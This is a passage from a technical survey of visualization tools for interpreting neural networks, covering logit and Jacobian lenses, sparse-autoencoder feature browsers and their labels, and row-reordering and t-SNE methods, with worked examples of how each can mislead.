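It also lets the user test a cell by dragging its vector into another prompt. In one example, the user dragged the vector at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into the same layer of a prompt about the Colosseum, and the model's answer to the second prompt changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Lincroft and colleagues take this as evidence that the output depended on the words decoded from the cell, where "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. However, dragging moves the entire vector, including everything the logit lens fails to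 decode, so something other than the decoded words may have changed the answer.

### A lens for words the model might say later

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic introduced another correction, the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in a layer's vector would change the final vector, both at the same position and at later ones. It averages these effects over 1,000 prompts to get one table J for each layer, then decodes J·x instead of x. In the two-unit network, if the later layers only swap the units back, J is that same swap. It turns (2, 4) into (4, 2), so "Tokyo" ranks first again.

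Because J includes effects on later positions, the decoded words need not be predictions of the next token. When the researchers asked a model to count to five and "introspect deeply", the words "halfway" and "done" appeared at middle layers, although neither was in the prompt or the answer.

Their viewer opens with a grid of top-ranked words. When the developer pins a word, a heat map shows its rank at every layer and position. This brings back the single-colour heat map for one readable row at a time. Selecting a position lists the top-ranked words at all its layers, and selecting a layer lists them at all positions.

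The readings in roughly the first third of the layers are still mostly noise. The method also captures only single-token concepts, and the researchers find that it misses most of the model's features. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that the lens will be useful for generating hypotheses but will also produce many false positives.

### Learned features as rows

A developer who wants rows that stand for concepts instead of words can replace the units with learned features. The usual method is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions from a large collection:

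f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The list f contains one value per feature, and x̂ is the approximation of x computed from those values. The autoencoder is trained to make x̂ close to x while using as few features as possible. For one layer of Gemma-2-9b, an autoencoder replaces 3,584 units with 16,384 features, of which typically fewer than 1% are active at any token. The new activation matrix has more rows than the old one, but nearly all its cells are zero.

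The features describe x̂, which only approximates the original vector x. Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds the vector (4, 2) as (3.6, 0.8). Measured by squared length, as is usual, the error is only 8% of the vector, but the second unit, which determined the score for "the", has lost 60% of its value. A tool that draws only features has no row for the difference x − x̂ and gives no sign that anything is missing. None of the feature browsers described here draws this difference.

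### From a concept to a feature

ConceptViz helps a developer find one useful row among so many. The developer enters a concept, and a language model suggests a more precise wording. The tool then compares the query with the written label of every feature in all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b. It ranks the layers by how many features each contributes to the 10, 100 and 1,000 best matches, and averages the three ranks, so a layer that comes first, third and fifth scores 3. The top-10 list can't separate most layers, because ten features come from at most ten layers and the other 16 or more tie at zero.

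In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user searched for "plant" and accepted a suggested query about cultivation and agriculture. The user then chose layer 4, zoomed into the layer's map and picked the feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics".

The next step was to check the label against the feature's activity. ConceptViz plots text passages as points, ranked on one axis by how strongly they activate the feature and on the other by how closely they match its label. If the label is good, the points lie near the diagonal. One passage, in which "plant" meant a factory, activated the feature strongly but matched the label poorly. The feature apparently responds to the word "plant" itself, and the label covers only one of the word's senses.

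Finally, the user steered the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the layer's vectors while it wrote about a beautiful garden:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction.

A positive strength produced more botanical words, and a negative one moved the text away from plants. This is better evidence than a label because it shows that the direction affects what the model writes. But a prompt about a garden was unlikely to reveal the factory sense, so the steering test alone would have supported the incomplete label.

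The activation check was more informative in another case. A user typed in names and found that a feature close to one for superheroes activated on entertainment franchises such as *Harry Potter* but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend.

### Labels from another model

Language models write most feature labels, working from passages in which the feature is active. Marcílio-Jr and Eler marked the active token in each passage with double angle brackets before passing it to GPT-5 mini. Some of the resulting labels mention the brackets, including one about tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup" and another about symbols placed inside them. The brackets almost certainly came from the labelling procedure, not from the text that activated the features. The map places features by the wording of their labels, so the mistake may also have helped put these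 features in the same group, which covers programming, glyphs and emojis.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a browser for finding such errors. For each feature, it shows three labels, each from a different language model, along with the phrases on which the labels agree and several automatic scores. Experts judge a few features, and a classifier extends their judgments to the rest.

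Three experts used it on 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9b, and 45% to 51% of the features were categorized as well explained. These figures are rough because each expert's judgments determined the category of only about 100 features, and the classifier labelled the rest. Kim and colleagues compared both sets of labels with a reference set that one member of their team had labelled with help from a language model. The experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the five categories, while the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29.

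Automatic scores alone were not enough, because 58% of the features labeled as noise in the reference set were scored as well explained. Noise features are those with no coherent pattern in what activates them.

An accurate label can also mislead. One expert found a feature that was active for words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that was active only for "state". The first feature seemed to cover every such word except "state". Both labels were accurate, and the gap became visible only when DECODE showed the two features side by side. A developer who used the first feature to find words beginning with "sta" would have missed "state", one of the most common.

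### A second model to explain the display

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) extends automatic description from single features to whole displays. The tool, ELIA, examines OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. A heat map shows how much each input token influenced each output token, and a PCA plot compares the prompt's final vector with those for about 120 kinds of task. A third display graphs the active learned features layer by layer, with links showing how they influence one another.

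ELIA gives a picture of the display and a short summary of the main numbers to Qwen2.5-VL, a larger model that can process images. Qwen2.5-VL writes an explanation in plain language, then lists the factual claims in it. A program checks the numerical claims against the data, and Qwen2.5-VL judges the claims that a program can't check. ELIA shows the verdicts to the user. Between 87% and 100% of the claims passed, depending on the display.

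The published examples show that a claim can pass the check without evidence that its interpretation is right. One claim was that the link between a full stop and the word "It", with a score of 0.32, suggests that the model "recognized the need to start a new sentence". The checker marked it as verified because both tokens' scores were above a threshold, which confirms the number but not the interpretation. Another claim, that early layers encode the basic elements of the text, passed because it matched "a well-established general principle". An explanation that repeats what textbooks say about transformers could therefore pass even if the graph showed something different.

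ELIA's graph has only 512 features per layer, compared with 16,384 for the smaller model in ConceptViz, so it may well omit more. Eidt and Feldhus tested whether the graph's features matter by removing the features and paths that ELIA had singled out. This changed the output probabilities much more than removing random ones, which supports the choice of features in the graph but not the sentences written about them.

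In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. *MoEXViz* (2026) describes a viewer that shows this routing token by token. A row showing which experts processed each token needs no label, because the routing is recorded directly, but it doesn't explain what the experts did.

### What became of filtering and reordering

The operations that DRLViz and LSTMVis offered for units survive unevenly in these tools:

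| Tool | Overview | Filtering | Reordering | Linked selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InTraVisTo | Grid of layers and tokens | Strongest attention links only | Candidate words ranked within a cell | None described between grid and flow diagram |
| LensLapse | Grid for one checkpoint | Cells that changed since a chosen checkpoint | Top ten words ranked within a cell | A pinned cell appears in charts over training and over layers |
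| PatchLens | Grid of tokens and layers | Folded layers | Top ten words ranked within a cell | A click highlights the cell's row, its column and the cells that could have influenced it |
| ConceptViz | Zoomable map of one layer's features | Features that match a concept | Layers ranked by match | Chosen tokens highlight other active features on the map |
| DECODE | Flow diagram of features by category | Draggable thresholds on scores | Features ranked by how much they need checking | A chosen feature opens its passages and labels |
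| ELIA | Graph of active features | Views of one feature or part of the graph | Kinds of task ranked by similarity | None described between its three displays |

The grids don't need to reorder their rows, because layers and tokens already have an order. Only the words inside a cell need ranking. Features, like units, have no meaningful order, so the feature browsers have to supply one. DECODE uses a simple ranking that starts with typical examples, followed by those its classifier labels with the least confidence, and then those that several classifiers label differently.

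ConceptViz and the map by Marcílio-Jr and Eler both arrange features by their labels, so two features that are always active together can end up far apart if their labels use different words. ConceptViz partly makes up for this by letting the developer select a token and see which other features are active there. None of the tools in the table is described as letting a developer brush a stretch of text and sort the features by how much they change within it, as DRLViz does for units.

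## Does reordering the rows reveal structure?

DRLViz offers five row orders, four that rank rows by a criterion and one that places similar rows together. Ranking can bring an interesting row to the top of the screen, but neighbouring rows may have nothing in common except their scores. Groups of units can be visible when rows are ordered by similarity, though an unusual unit may end up anywhere.

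### Four ways to score a unit

Jaunet and colleagues call their ranking criteria ACTIVATION, CHANGE, STABLE and SIMILAR. For a unit c with the value h(t, c) at step t of an episode:

- ACTIVATION = Σ |h(t, c)|, added up over all n steps.
- CHANGE = Σ |h(t, c) − h(t+1, c)|, added up over every pair of consecutive steps.
- STABLE uses the CHANGE score but puts the smallest first.
- SIMILAR = |average of h(t, c) over all n steps − average of h(t, c) over k selected steps|.

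Flipping a unit's arbitrary sign changes none of these scores because they use absolute values. Jaunet and colleagues suggest that ACTIVATION brings up the units most involved in decisions, and CHANGE the ones the network uses most. But unlike DynamicsExplorer's contributions, neither formula includes the weights that turn the hidden state into actions.

The paper describes SIMILAR inconsistently. The text says that it shows units with constant activations during the selected interval, while the table of criteria says that it shows units whose average differs between the interval and the rest of the episode. The formula fits the table. It does use the average of the whole episode instead of the average outside the interval, but this can't affect the ranking. If the averages inside and outside are m_in and m_out, the overall average is (k/n)m_in + (1 − k/n)m_out, and therefore

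SIMILAR = (1 − k/n) |m_out − m_in|.

The factor 1 − k/n is the same for every unit.

### Four units over six steps

Suppose a memory has four units and the developer is looking for the flag unit, which switches on at step 4. The last column compares steps 4 to 6 with the whole episode.

| Unit | Values at steps 1 to 6 | ACTIVATION | CHANGE | SIMILAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
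| Oscillator | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.17 |
| Constant | 0.8 at every step | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead | 0 at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ACTIVATION puts the constant unit first and the flag third. CHANGE puts the oscillator first, and STABLE ties the constant unit and the dead unit for first. Over the whole episode, only SIMILAR puts the flag first.

DRLViz can also rank the rows using only the brushed steps, but this does not reliably put the flag first. Over steps 4 to 6, ACTIVATION ranks the flag first, with 2.7 against 2.4 for the constant unit, but a constant unit at 0.95 would have ranked higher. STABLE gives the flag, the constant unit and the dead unit the same score. Even if the developer brushes only steps 3 and 4, where the flag switches on, CHANGE still ranks the oscillator higher, by 1.0 to 0.9.

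SIMILAR misses units that are silent before the selected steps and then swing evenly between positive and negative, because their average stays near zero. MultiRNNExplorer would detect these units because it compares whole distributions. SIMILAR also requires the developer to select the right steps beforehand, so it works more like LSTMVis than like an overview.

The formulas also give reason to doubt that the rankings helped much in the DRLViz study. Expert 1 sorted by CHANGE, but the two flag units stayed blue throughout the selected stretch. Unless they fluctuated within the blue range, CHANGE should have put them near the bottom, so the expert probably spotted them by eye. STABLE would have ranked Expert 3's armour unit highly, but it would have done the same for any units that did nothing. The two experts who preferred STABLE said it highlights units that differ from the rest. If they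 meant units that behave differently during the selected stretch, SIMILAR was the criterion they wanted.

### Ranking, then changing the input

*Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents DRLIVE, a tool for examining agents with recurrent memory that play Atari games. DRLIVE summarizes long episodes and sorts the units by a set of metrics to prioritize the important ones. The developer can then alter the network's inputs interactively to diagnose what the units have captured.

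For example, a high-ranking unit might appear to follow the ball in a game. In recorded episodes the ball and the paddle often move together, so the unit could be following either. A developer can find out which by moving only the ball. DRLViz's experts couldn't change the input this way, and had to wait for an episode that happened to distinguish between competing explanations, as the armour episodes did. Changing the input shows what a unit responds to, but the agent's choices may not depend on that unit.

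### One-dimensional t-SNE

*Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs* (Fekete, 2014) recommends ordering rows by similarity instead of clustering them, because ordering postpones the decision about where to divide the rows and avoids creating clusters that don't make sense. RNNVis, by contrast, assigns every unit to a cluster before it draws anything.

*Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network* shows that reordering the rows can reveal structure. Carter and colleagues drew a heat map of the 500 units in an LSTM that generates handwriting, with one row per unit and one column per line segment. With the rows in their stored order, a reader might pick out one or two interesting ones. The researchers suspected that units work together, so they sorted the rows with one-dimensional t-SNE.

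In the new order, rows 11 to 70 seemed sensitive to slightly different directions and curvatures of the pen's path. The rows from about 427 onwards seemed related to lifting the pen, and row 494 appeared to predict when the pen would soon lift. Between these groups were rows for horizontal position (around 136), vertical position (around 236) and position within a word (242). Clicking a row colours the handwriting by that unit's activity, so readers can check these interpretations.

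The result of reordering depends on how similarity between rows is measured. Carter and colleagues first blurred each row over time, so that two units with the same activity one step apart would still count as similar. They then tried a measure that favours rows whose sharp changes line up, and settled on one based on percentiles of a unit's activity in a neighbourhood, which gave "slightly better results". They don't report a numerical score for this comparison. If they judged it by how the heat map looked, they chose the measure partly because it produced a tidy picture.

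DRLViz uses this ordering but applies it to absolute values, which can change a row's neighbours. In the four-unit example, the oscillator's absolute value is 0.5 at every step, so it becomes a second constant unit. Its straight-line distance from the real constant unit falls from 2.31 to 0.73, and the two become nearest neighbours, whereas the oscillator was originally nearest to the dead unit. Taking absolute values would also largely remove the switch from blue to orange in Expert 3's armour unit. Carter and colleagues flip mostly negative rows, which avoids this problem because it preserves changes of sign within a row.

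### How Rastermap orders rows

Neuroscientists have the same kind of matrix, with a row for each neuron and a column for each moment, and their recordings can contain tens of thousands of rows. Stringer, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Rastermap*, describe an ordering method designed for them. It has five steps:

1. Standardize each row to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and compress it to a few hundred numbers with a method closely related to PCA.
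2. Group the rows into clusters, typically 100, so that each row is roughly a scaled copy of its cluster's average pattern.
3. Measure how well each cluster's activity predicts every other cluster's activity a short time later.
4. Rearrange the clusters until the table of these measurements looks as much as possible like a target table.
5. Create ten positions per cluster by interpolating between neighbouring clusters, and assign each row to the position whose pattern it matches best.

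Step 3 is the main difference from t-SNE. If cᵢ(t) is the standardized activity of cluster i and T is the number of time steps, the similarity from cluster i to cluster j is

S(i, j) = the largest value of (1/T) Σ cᵢ(t − τ) cⱼ(t) for any delay τ from 0 to a chosen maximum.

S(i, j) and S(j, i) can differ, so the order has a direction. Suppose unit A is active only at step 1, unit B only at step 2 and unit C only at step 3 of a four-step episode. All three are equally far apart in straight-line distance, so no order is better than another by that measure. With a maximum delay of one step and no standardization, S(A, B) and S(B, C) are both 1/4, and every other similarity between different units is zero. If the target rewards only adjacent pairs, the order A, B, C scores 0.5, the reverse order scores 0, and no other order scores more than 0.25.

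The actual target is a mixture of two tables:

M = (1 − w) M_global + w M_local.

For clusters i and j at positions xᵢ and xⱼ in the order, the value in the global table is −log(|xᵢ − xⱼ| + 0.001), which falls slowly with distance. Values in the local table fall so fast that adjacent clusters get about 400 times as much weight as clusters two places apart. Rastermap sets both tables to zero below the diagonal, which makes earlier activity come first, and scales them to the same average. It searches for the order that maximizes Σ M(i, j) S(i, j). Starting from a rough order, it tries moving each cluster to every other position and keeps the best move. When moving one cluster no longer helps, it tries moving two adjacent clusters together, then three, and so on.

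The user's choice of w affects which patterns appear. Stringer and colleagues set w to 0.75 for mice running through virtual corridors, because the neurons that fired in sequence along a corridor ended up together only when w was above zero. They set w to 0 for mice behaving spontaneously in the dark, in which they saw no such sequences.

With fewer than 200 rows, Rastermap can skip clustering and interpolation and order the rows directly. DRLViz's 128-unit memory is small enough for this, but its earlier 512-unit agent and the 650-unit layers in LSTMVis would need clustering. Sorting takes less than 10 seconds for 100 clusters and 20 to 30 seconds for 150, so 128 rows should take a time in between. That is fast enough for a menu option in DRLViz but too slow to update every time the developer brushes a new stretch.

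Rastermap has its own interactive interface. The project's web page (Pachitariu, *Rastermap*) lists NumPy arrays among the supported file formats, so a developer could save an activation matrix from Python and open it directly.

A hidden state needs some preparation, however. Step 3 looks for the largest positive correlation, so it treats a flag that rises from 0 to 0.9 and one that falls from 0 to −0.9 as opposites. Because a unit's sign is arbitrary, the developer should deal with signs first, as Carter and colleagues did. Standardizing can also mislead, because it makes a row that varies by only a thousandth look as active as any other. Stringer and colleagues have seen no such problems in their data, but they exclude neurons that hardly fire.

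### Recovering a shuffled order

It is hard to tell whether an order is right for a real recording, so Stringer and colleagues simulated 6,000 neurons with a known order, shuffled them, and tested whether each method could restore it. The neurons belonged to five modules. In two, neurons fired in sequence. Another responded to a range of stimuli, and a fourth responded to a single stimulus with various delays and durations. The fifth had broad, overlapping patterns with a few strong components and many weak ones, as real recordings do. Stringer and colleagues also added some of the fifth module's activity to all the neurons in the other four modules, as a kind of background noise.

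Rastermap was compared with other methods in ten simulations, using two measures. The triplet score takes three neurons from one module at a time and counts how often they are in the right order. The contamination score takes two neurons from the same module and counts how many of the neurons between them belong elsewhere. Rastermap had better triplet scores than every other method on the two sequence modules and the module with broad patterns. On the other two modules, t-SNE and UMAP (another projection method) did about as well. Rastermap also had the lowest contamination, except on the module with delayed responses, where all the methods were similar. t-SNE typically split modules into pieces and placed them far apart.

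These results show that a similarity ordering can recover a real order from noisy data, but they are less conclusive about which method is better. Stringer and colleagues designed Rastermap to model sequences and slowly decaying correlations, and it had an advantage in the triplet scores only in the three modules built from those patterns. Nobody knows whether a game-playing agent's hidden state has either property. If the hidden state consists mostly of flags that switch on once and stay on, the modules on which Rastermap and t-SNE tied may be more relevant.

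Stringer and colleagues also repeated the ordering with 20 random seeds. Rastermap's quality varied less than t-SNE's, and most of its variation came from the initial clustering. A matrix with fewer than 200 rows avoids that source of variation. A developer who uses t-SNE to order 128 rows should run it several times and distrust any group that doesn't appear in every run.

Some of the best evidence comes from a real recording of a rat running back and forth along a track. Rastermap grouped together neurons that responded to running but not to the rat's position. All of them were fast-spiking interneurons, which researchers identify by the shape of their electrical spikes. Rastermap ordered the neurons using only the timing of their activity, so the match with cell type is independent evidence that the group was real.

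### Networks that play Atari games

Stringer and colleagues also applied Rastermap to four networks trained to play Atari games, using the units from all the layers at once. The results varied with the game:

- In *Pong*, units became active in a sequence that repeated with every volley. One part of the sequence covered the ball's movement to the right and another its movement to the left.
- In *Enduro*, a racing game, mostly separate groups of units were active by day, by night, in fog and on ice. The few units that were active in more than one of these conditions were generally in the higher layers.
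- In *Space Invaders* and *Seaquest*, the units still formed sequences, but these were less orderly.

In all four games, Rastermap grouped the units of the value network together without information about which layer each unit came from. The value network estimates how good the current situation is, and its units had nearly identical activity that followed this estimate. Stringer and colleagues suggest that training may not have given these units enough information to differ from one another. For a developer, such a block of near-identical rows is a clue that this part of the network may have more units than it needs.

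These networks have no recurrent memory, though. Their units respond to what is on the screen, so the sequences in *Pong* may just follow the ball across it. Much of the structure in *Enduro* also reflects changes in the graphics. The examples show that Rastermap can organize rows of activity from an artificial network, but not that it would group the units an agent uses to remember something it can no longer see.

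### Structure that does not fit on a line

Reordering arranges the rows along only one dimension, and some structure needs more. Suppose 100 units each respond to one square of a 10-by-10 floor. The floor has 180 pairs of adjacent squares, but a list of 100 rows has only 99 pairs of adjacent rows. Any order must therefore separate at least 81 pairs of units whose squares are adjacent. If the list runs along the first row of squares, back along the second and so on, some adjacent squares end up 19 places apart.

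Stringer and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation of 30,000 neurons, each of which responded to a place on a two-dimensional map. Both Rastermap and t-SNE arranged the neurons along a winding path that filled the map. Using 800 clusters instead of 100 kept more of the closest neighbours together, but the path was just as hard to interpret.

Real data can have many more dimensions than that. When Stringer and colleagues showed 5,000 natural photographs to a mouse and recorded almost 70,000 neurons, the ordered heat map looked largely unorganized, apart from some neurons affected by running. Groups of neurons in neighbouring rows responded to similar parts and features of the images, but this became visible only when the team calculated each group's preferred image pattern. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, gave a similar result on the same photographs.

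This is a serious limitation for navigation agents, since a position on a map has two coordinates. Ordering units along a line works well for flags and sequences, but not for units that each respond to a different place. A developer who sees neat blocks of flags above disordered rows might wrongly conclude that the agent remembers events but not places, because the ordering failed to show the places. Stringer and colleagues recommend other methods for such data, including projections to more than one dimension.

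### How the order changes what viewers see

Research on reordering matrices has mostly concerned tables that represent networks, such as groups of friends. These tables have a row and a column for each person, and a filled cell wherever two people are connected. *Matrix Reordering Methods for Table and Network Visualization* (Behrisch, Bach and colleagues, 2016) surveys this work. Viewers can estimate the number of connections or find the best-connected person with the rows and columns in any order, but they need a suitable order to identify groups. The same probably holds for activation matrices. A developer can see that most rows are grey in any order, but can't easily see that twelve rows switch on together if those rows are scattered.

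Behrisch and colleagues compared 35 ordering algorithms on 150 networks, producing 4,348 usable pictures. One of the simplest algorithms sorts rows by their sum, much as ACTIVATION does with absolute values. They scored each picture by how close the filled cells were to the diagonal, since a low total distance usually indicates clear blocks. Two algorithms tended to produce either very good scores or noise, depending on the network. When a fast algorithm revealed a pattern, a more sophisticated one seldom improved it much.

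In the survey, algorithms designed to find blocks mostly show no pattern when the data have no blocks, so a visible pattern is some evidence of structure. However, some algorithms gather all the filled cells into a band around the diagonal even when the cells inside the band are disordered, and the clean outline then comes from the algorithm. A noisy picture can mean either that the data have no structure or that the algorithm has missed it.

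Behrisch, Schreck and Pfister (2019), in *GUIRO*, add that different algorithms can produce very different patterns from the same data, and that even a single algorithm can produce different patterns from one run to the next. They also describe what they call the noise-cluster anti-pattern, in which an algorithm separates rows that a viewer would group together, or groups rows that look unrelated. Their tool, GUIRO, lets users compare 70 algorithms on their own data. Users can also drag single rows or reorder only a selected group, whereas DRLViz's menu applies one order to all the rows. In a guided study with 12 people, Behrisch and colleagues found that these methods helped even inexperienced users understand the patterns.

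These findings don't transfer directly to activation matrices. In the network tables, rows and columns move together, and a block on the diagonal is a group of connected people. In an activation matrix, the columns stay in time order, and a block is a set of units active during the same period. Behrisch and colleagues' survey leaves the patterns in general data tables to future work. *ReorderBench* (2024) notes that the field lacks a large, varied collection of matrices with a suitable way to score the patterns. Hidden states take continuous values, but the paper notes that an earlier collection was limited to binary matrices. It also describes newer methods that use deep learning to avoid choosing an algorithm by trial and error.

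### Order from noise

Some ways of sorting rows produce a pattern from any data, so that pattern isn't evidence about the network. Sorting rows of noise by activation gives a gradual change from strong colours at the top to paler ones at the bottom. Sorting them by the time of each row's highest value gives a diagonal line of peaks, which looks like a sequence of units passing a signal along.

Ordering rows by similarity can make unrelated rows look related, because there are so many pairs to compare. With 128 rows there are 8,128 pairs. If the rows were independent random noise and the developer had selected 20 steps, about one pair would have a correlation above 0.73 by chance. The ordering would tend to place those two rows next to each other, where they would look related. Over all 525 steps of an episode, the equivalent correlation is only about 0.16, so the risk of being misled is greater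 when a developer reorders on a short selection. Real hidden states increase that risk because they often change slowly, and two slowly changing rows can easily drift in the same direction for 20 steps.

The best way to guard against chance patterns is to calculate the row order on some of the data and look at the rest. DRLViz makes this easy because it keeps the row order when the developer opens another episode. If rows that were neighbours in the first episode still rise and fall together in the others, the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Otherwise, the order describes only the first episode.

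Another check is to put randomized data through the same procedure. Stringer and colleagues did this when they used Rastermap to sort trials instead of neurons, in recordings of mice that turned a wheel to show which side of a screen had the stronger pattern. Trials with slow responses ended up at both ends of the order, which generally corresponded to the start and end of the session.

The direction of each order was arbitrary, so the team reversed it whenever the first ten trials came later in the session, on average, than the last ten. This rule would produce a slight trend even in random orders, so they compared the results with shuffled orders that had gone through the same step. They then found that many neurons in every brain area were more active either early or late in the session, perhaps because the mice became less thirsty or less motivated. A developer could sort an agent's episodes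 in the same way, for example to find out whether its failures have similar hidden states, and then test the suspected difference on episodes left out of the sorting.

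## Do clusters selected with a lasso reflect real network states?

t-SNE can arrange hidden states as well as rows. On a two-dimensional map of an episode's hidden states, a developer can lasso a group of dots and examine the matching time steps. The group is most informative if it corresponds to a real state of the network, meaning a region of hidden states that the network enters under particular conditions and that is separate from the rest. But a tidy group can also come from the projection itself, or from the fact that hidden states change little from one step to the next.

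### How t-SNE arranges the dots

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE, which tries to preserve each point's near neighbours, in 2008. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the calculation:

1. For each hidden state i, turn its distances d to the other hidden states into probabilities: p(j|i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σᵢ²).
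2. Adjust σᵢ until the probabilities spread over a chosen number of neighbours, called the perplexity.
3. Average p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divide by the number of points, which gives P(i, j).
4. Place the dots on the map and compute Q(i, j), which is proportional to 1 / (1 + squared distance on the map). Then move the dots to reduce Σ P(i, j) log(P(i, j) / Q(i, j)).

Suppose a hidden state has three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3. With σ = 1, t-SNE assigns them probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. If the distances were 10, 20 and 30, it would set σ to 10 and assign the same probabilities. It therefore tends to draw tight and loose groups at similar sizes. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) projected two groups of points, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the groups looked about the same size.

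Distances between groups are unreliable for a similar reason. With σ at 1, the term exp(−d²/2) is about 2 × 10⁻²² for a point 10 away and even smaller for a point 50 away. Both values are practically zero, so t-SNE can barely distinguish the two distances. Wattenberg and colleagues tested this with three groups, placing one pair five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities, the groups looked equally spaced. A perplexity of 50 showed the spacing well with 50 points per group, but none of the settings they tried worked with 200 points per group.

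### Weak clusters that look strong

t-SNE can also make a slight separation look dramatic. Bergam and colleagues trace this to a simple property: adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. In step 1, the constant multiplies every exponential by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), and this factor cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction.

t-SNE can draw exactly the same two clusters for two datasets with very different separation. In one, any two points are 1 apart if they are in the same group and 3 apart if they are not, so the silhouette score, a common measure of separation, is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. In the other, every squared distance is 100 larger, so the distances are 10.05 and 10.44 and the score is 0.04. Bergam and colleagues prove that weakly clustered data like this exists for any clustered t-SNE map and produces the same map. They also constructed an example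 for a real dataset of 2,638 cells.

Hidden states could come close to this situation if, for example, each of 128 units fluctuates independently from step to step, which adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. The map could then show a wide gap between two groups whose difference is small compared with that amount. The groups would still be real, since adding a constant preserves the order of the distances, but the difference between them might matter little to the network.

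t-SNE can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that it can't draw one point far away from all the others, and in their experiments outliers often ended up inside a cluster. A lasso around a cluster could therefore include a few highly unusual moments, such as the step at which an agent fails.

### The case for the lasso

To use a lasso, the developer only needs to see which dots belong together, not the sizes of groups or the distances between them. t-SNE is best suited to this task. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, compared the main projection methods across seven tasks. They rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for identifying neighbours, clusters and outliers, and PCA as better for judging distances, densities and the separation between classes. In a user study they cite, people identified clusters most accurately on t-SNE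 and UMAP maps. Earlier proofs cited by Bergam and colleagues also show that t-SNE keeps sufficiently well-separated clusters apart.

People can also select shapes that clustering algorithms handle badly. If the dots form two long parallel bands, a person sees two groups, but k-means may cut both bands in half because it assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. The developer also doesn't have to choose the number of clusters beforehand.

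The linked views make the selection much more useful because they immediately show when and where the selected steps occurred. Users spend only a few seconds checking a group that has no apparent meaning. Together, the lasso and linked views help users quickly find questions to ask about the network.

Problems arise when developers assume that a lassoed cluster is a real network state. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) finds that scientists often use projections both to explore data and to confirm findings, in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 visual analytics papers that used projections. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them, and many used it for tasks it does not suit. They also interviewed 12 practitioners, eight of whom had adjusted the settings by hand to get an interpretable or attractive map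 with well-separated clusters. Adjusting the settings can produce clusters even when the data has none. Wattenberg and colleagues produced striking clumps from 500 random points by setting the perplexity to 2.

### Clusters of consecutive steps

In the DRLViz study, the cluster Expert 3 lassoed was a single run of consecutive steps. It could reflect a distinct state of the network, but a segment of any smoothly changing sequence would look the same. A GRU's activations tend to change smoothly because it blends old values with new ones at every step and the camera image usually changes only a little between steps.

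A smooth random sequence shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each of 128 units follows

x(t) = 0.95 x(t−1) + 0.31 e(t),

where e(t) is fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The units remember no items and track no goals. Yet the expected squared distance between two hidden states k steps apart is 256(1 − 0.95ᵏ):

| Steps apart | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
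| 10 | 103 |
| 50 | 236 |
| Very far apart | 256 |

At a perplexity of 30, most of a step's close neighbours are the 15 or so steps on either side of it. t-SNE therefore tends to draw the sequence as a winding curve, and it may also break the curve into pieces. When Wattenberg and colleagues projected points along a knotted but unbroken loop, three of five runs at a perplexity of 2 put artificial breaks in it. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs gave the same picture.

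A developer who lassoes one of the pieces will often find an event that seems to explain where it starts or stops. If ten notable events occur at random times in a 525-step episode, there is about a one in three chance that at least one falls within five steps of the start or end of an arbitrary stretch.

The developer can test whether smoothness alone produces the clusters by comparing the real map with maps of smooth random sequences. PCA first converts the hidden states into uncorrelated components. For each component, the developer measures the variance and the correlation between consecutive steps, then generates a random series with the same two values. The developer projects 19 sequences made this way, using the same settings as for the real one, and shuffles all 20 maps together. A colleague who has not seen the real map then picks the most clustered one. A random guess would have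 only a one in 20 chance of picking the real map. If the colleague picks a different map, smoothness alone may explain the clusters.

Smoothness also doesn't easily explain an unusually large jump in the original hidden states at the step where the cluster ends, or a cluster that contains separate stretches of one episode or stretches from different episodes. In the second case, the network must have returned to similar hidden states, but perhaps only because the agent was looking at the same wall again. The developer should therefore also project the image features that enter the GRU. If the same cluster appears there, it may have nothing to do with memory.

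### Selecting states, then ranking units

After drawing a lasso, the developer usually wants to know which units set the group apart. DRLViz's SIMILAR criterion ranks units by comparing averages, but using it here is circular because the lasso has already selected the steps by their activations, so some units are bound to differ.

The clearest case is a single unit whose values follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Splitting the values at their median gives an upper half with an average of √(2/π), or about 0.8, and a lower half with an average of about −0.8. These averages differ by 1.6 standard deviations even though no cluster exists and the split falls where values are most common.

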